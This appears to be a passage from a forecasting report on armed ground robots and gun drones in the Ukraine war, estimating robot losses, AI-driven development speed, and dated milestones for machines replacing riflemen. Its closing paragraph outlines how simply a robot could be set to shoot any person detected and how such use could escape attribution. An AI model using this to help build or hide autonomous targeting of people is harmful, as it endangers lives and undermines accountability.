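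Replacing riflemen would also take many machines. Placing one gun robot every 400 metres along Ukraine's 1,200-kilometre front would require 3,000 robots at a time. That spacing is at the denser end of what soldiers keep in the thinnest sectors. If each robot survives for 45 days on average, which is probably generous, Ukraine would lose about 24,000 a year. That is nearly half of the 50,000 ground robots Zelensky has asked industry for, and most of those are meant to carry supplies. Ukraine could perhaps replace those losses, but only after building far more robots and repair workshops, and the robots still couldn't do some of a rifleman's work, such as searching a cellar.

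Better software can make up for some of these limits. A gun that hits with half its shots needs a fifth as much ammunition as one that hits with a tenth, so its robot can carry less or stay out longer. AI may also help engineers design better batteries and run factories. But these gains take time to reach the front. Suppose a new gun robot takes five years to develop: two for software and design, and three for physical trials, factory equipment and training. If AI makes the software and design work ten times faster, the project still takes 3.2 years. To finish in one year, AI would have to speed up the physical work as well.

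### Possible dates

The dates below are judgements, and other people could reasonably choose different ones. Each range should contain the true date about three times in four if its assumptions hold. The middle column assumes that the war in Ukraine, or one like it, continues through 2028. The right-hand column assumes that it ends in 2027 and armies return to peacetime buying. Both assume that AI keeps improving quickly, no binding ban takes effect, and AI doesn't transform manufacturing before the mid-2030s.

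| Milestone | War continues | War ends in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| In an independent trial, a machine beats riflemen with computer sights at moving, half-hidden targets | 2027–2031 | 2028–2035 |
| At least three armies use automatic guns as a standard defence against drones | 2027–2029 | 2028–2032 |
| Most front-line brigades in one army use remotely controlled guns on ground robots every week | 2027–2029 | 2030–2037 |
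| Strong public evidence shows that a gun chose and shot a person by itself | 2027–2032 | 2029–2040 |
| Gun drones cost less per hit than exploding drones against soldiers | About a 25% chance by 2040 | About a 15% chance by 2040 |
| One large army does all its infantry's work with fewer than half the riflemen it needed in 2022 | 2031–2042 | 2036–2055 |

Gun drones may never cost less than exploding drones, so this report gives a probability that they will instead of a range of dates. A published trial in which a gun drone hit two or three people per flight and usually returned would raise that probability a lot. The most useful evidence on when robots might replace riflemen would be a robot unit taking a defended village, searching it and holding it through a month of bad weather. If AI transformed manufacturing within a few years, robots could replace riflemen a decade earlier than estimated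 here.

The range for guns that choose human targets is wide mainly because it would be hard to prove that a gun had chosen its own target. The technology may need little more than a ground robot, a detector that finds people and an order to shoot anyone who appears in a stretch of empty trenches. Investigators learned what guided the drones over Zaporizhzhia because they found the computers in the wreckage. A gun robot that drives home after firing leaves no computer for them to find, and its operator can say that he approved the shot.
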